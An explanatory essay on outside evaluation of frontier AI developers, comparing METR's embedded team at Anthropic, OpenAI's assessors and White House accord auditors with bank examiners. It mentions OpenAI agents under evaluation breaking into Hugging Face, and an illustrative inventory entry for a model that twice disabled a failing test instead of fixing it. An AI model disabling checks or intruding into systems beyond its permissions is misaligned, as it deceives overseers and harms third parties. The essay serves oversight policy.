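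So far, only synthetic data support the alarm. This simple version could also go off by mistake, because wider swings in costs would change the covariance even if the agent stayed the same. It works only for decisions with measurable costs, so it wouldn't help with complaint summaries.

Many firms may not yet be choosing between such methods. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings, 24 reported a formal policy for governing it, according to the same article. Some of the others may have a policy they didn't mention.

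A customer can find out whether a model suits its own business, but it would struggle to find out whether the model could deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon. Only people with access to the developer's systems can investigate those risks properly.

### Why an inventory should include unreleased models

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its release. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months to write code and run experiments. Mehta notes that internal deployments often involve the most capable versions and are among the least governed, because most AI product rules apply on release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model could not have prevented the break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development.

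Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument. But the reasoning is sound, because a model can damage a company's systems or interfere with the training of its successor as soon as someone gives it the means to act.

Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and listing every one in an inventory would be pointless. A developer could list a version once it can run code, use tools or affect other systems, including during a test. An inventory limited to the models staff use for their work would leave out models under evaluation, which may have unusual permissions and weakened safeguards.

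The entry also has to record more than the intended use. The table adapts some of the fields Mehta suggests for reports on internal models, and its details are invented.

| Field | Entry for an unreleased model |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Internal research; 300 staff and one automated coding system |
| Permissions | May change code in test projects; no internet access |
| Evidence of abilities | Hacking tests in March, close to the company's threshold |
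| Monitoring | Covers 80 percent of activity; excludes overnight experiments |
| Security | Parameters stored at two sites; last audit in February |
| Known problems | Twice disabled a failing software test instead of fixing the fault |
| Who can switch it off | The safety engineer on duty |
| Next review | In 30 days, or before any new permission |

A reader of this entry could see that the model had already avoided one kind of check and that nobody watched it overnight, neither of which would appear in a list of approved uses.

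METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was a step toward bank-style validation. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for model releases. The companies took part voluntarily and approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. In an essay quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the access began with a team from METR, which the company likened to resident bank examiners. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six METR employees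 have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

METR's first large project at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. That is about 27 person-weeks on a single question, compared with four to eight weeks for validating a stress-test model at a bank.

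METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results showed a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, which may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

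An outsider might have guessed at a speed-up from published test scores, but couldn't have checked it against staff numbers and computing. Inside access also revealed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

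In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is how effective challenge should work in its early stages, with informed people examining the evidence and saying publicly which parts of the company's conclusion they accept and which they dispute.

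However, readers have to take much of the dispute on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR could disclose that there were redactions, describe how they affected its findings, and share its main conclusions about risk. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over publication.

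### Incentives, competence and influence

METR has better incentives than a consultant paid by the developer. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money.

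METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, and Gyges argues that it is not independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

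These ties are a weakness, but METR's two critical reviews are evidence that they haven't silenced METR. It will face a harder test when a critical finding would prevent a profitable Anthropic release. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody threatens them.

On competence, METR has long experience of testing frontier models, and inside access lets it examine the company's monitoring as well as its models. But six people are few for the job, given that Silicon Valley Bank had about 20 supervisors and far simpler models. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Evaluators who hold developers' secrets also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public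 models, but believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

METR's influence is the least certain. Under the 2011 guidance, a challenge has influence if models or their use change as a result, so a published disagreement is only a first step. Evidence of influence would be Anthropic delaying or restricting a model, or correcting a report before publication, because METR objected.

Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments use AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. This could solve the shortage of staff, but a firm that builds a large department around one developer's work may find it hard to criticise that developer. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial independence, and it acknowledged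 that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had arranged outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI said the tests for GPT-5 covered subjects such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. It went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the last two of which study the inner workings of models.

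Using four organisations brings in different skills, and OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss a concern that two of them shared. But each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, so a serious problem could lie in an area that none of them is allowed to examine. A bank examiner, by contrast, who finds something odd in one department can ask to see another department's records.

The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A short delay may be useful if the report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before OpenAI fixes it. A long delay could mean that open-weight models catch up before anyone has had time to prepare.

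### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September 2026. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

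| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

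On paper, this arrangement resembles the system banks built after 2011, with an internal team, outside scrutiny and reports to the board. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That aim covers internal use as well as released products, which is an improvement on rules that apply only once a model is released.

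The commitments leave out much of what made bank validation independent. A company could fill its internal team with the engineers who built the model. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor who might check them. An auditor who started work on January 1 would therefore have no agreed standard to apply, which illustrates Cotra's objection. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The accord is also nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

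The deadlines are still useful because outsiders can check whether the companies meet them. By January it should be clear who the auditors are. Their contracts will matter more than their names, particularly the terms on what the auditors can see, whether they can publish, and whether the company can dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

### What no arrangement yet provides

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may publish | Power to stop a release |
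|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's funders; Anthropic supplies equipment and free use of its models | METR, subject to redactions | None |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion | No common standard for reporting | None announced |
| OpenAI's assessors | METR takes no payment; other assessors may have different terms | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay | None announced |
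| Auditors under the accord | The companies that hire them | No deadline for publishing results | None in the announced commitments |
| OCC examiners, for comparison | Banks, through compulsory fees | Examination reports are confidential | Can act against unsafe practices; must approve market-risk models |

Anthropic's evaluators are comparable to bank examiners in their access but not in their power. They can publish more than an OCC examiner can, but the examiner has legal authority to demand records, and the bank can't end the examination. National banks pay for the OCC, so payment by the overseen company isn't the decisive difference, but a bank can't withhold the fee because it dislikes a finding.

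An evaluator's report might persuade the European Commission or the US Commerce Department to restrict a model, but the evaluator can't require it.

The arrangements also cover only companies that agreed to them. The accord's six signatories don't include Amazon, which developed the open-weight model Ergo, or any Chinese developer. An open-weight model needs an independent check before release more than most models do, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

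A developer could close part of the gap without waiting for a law. It could promise to answer each serious finding in writing before releasing the model or extending its internal use, and to publish a notice if it ended an evaluator's access. The company would still make the final decision, but it could no longer ignore an objection the way JPMorgan ignored its validators' request for repairs in 2012.
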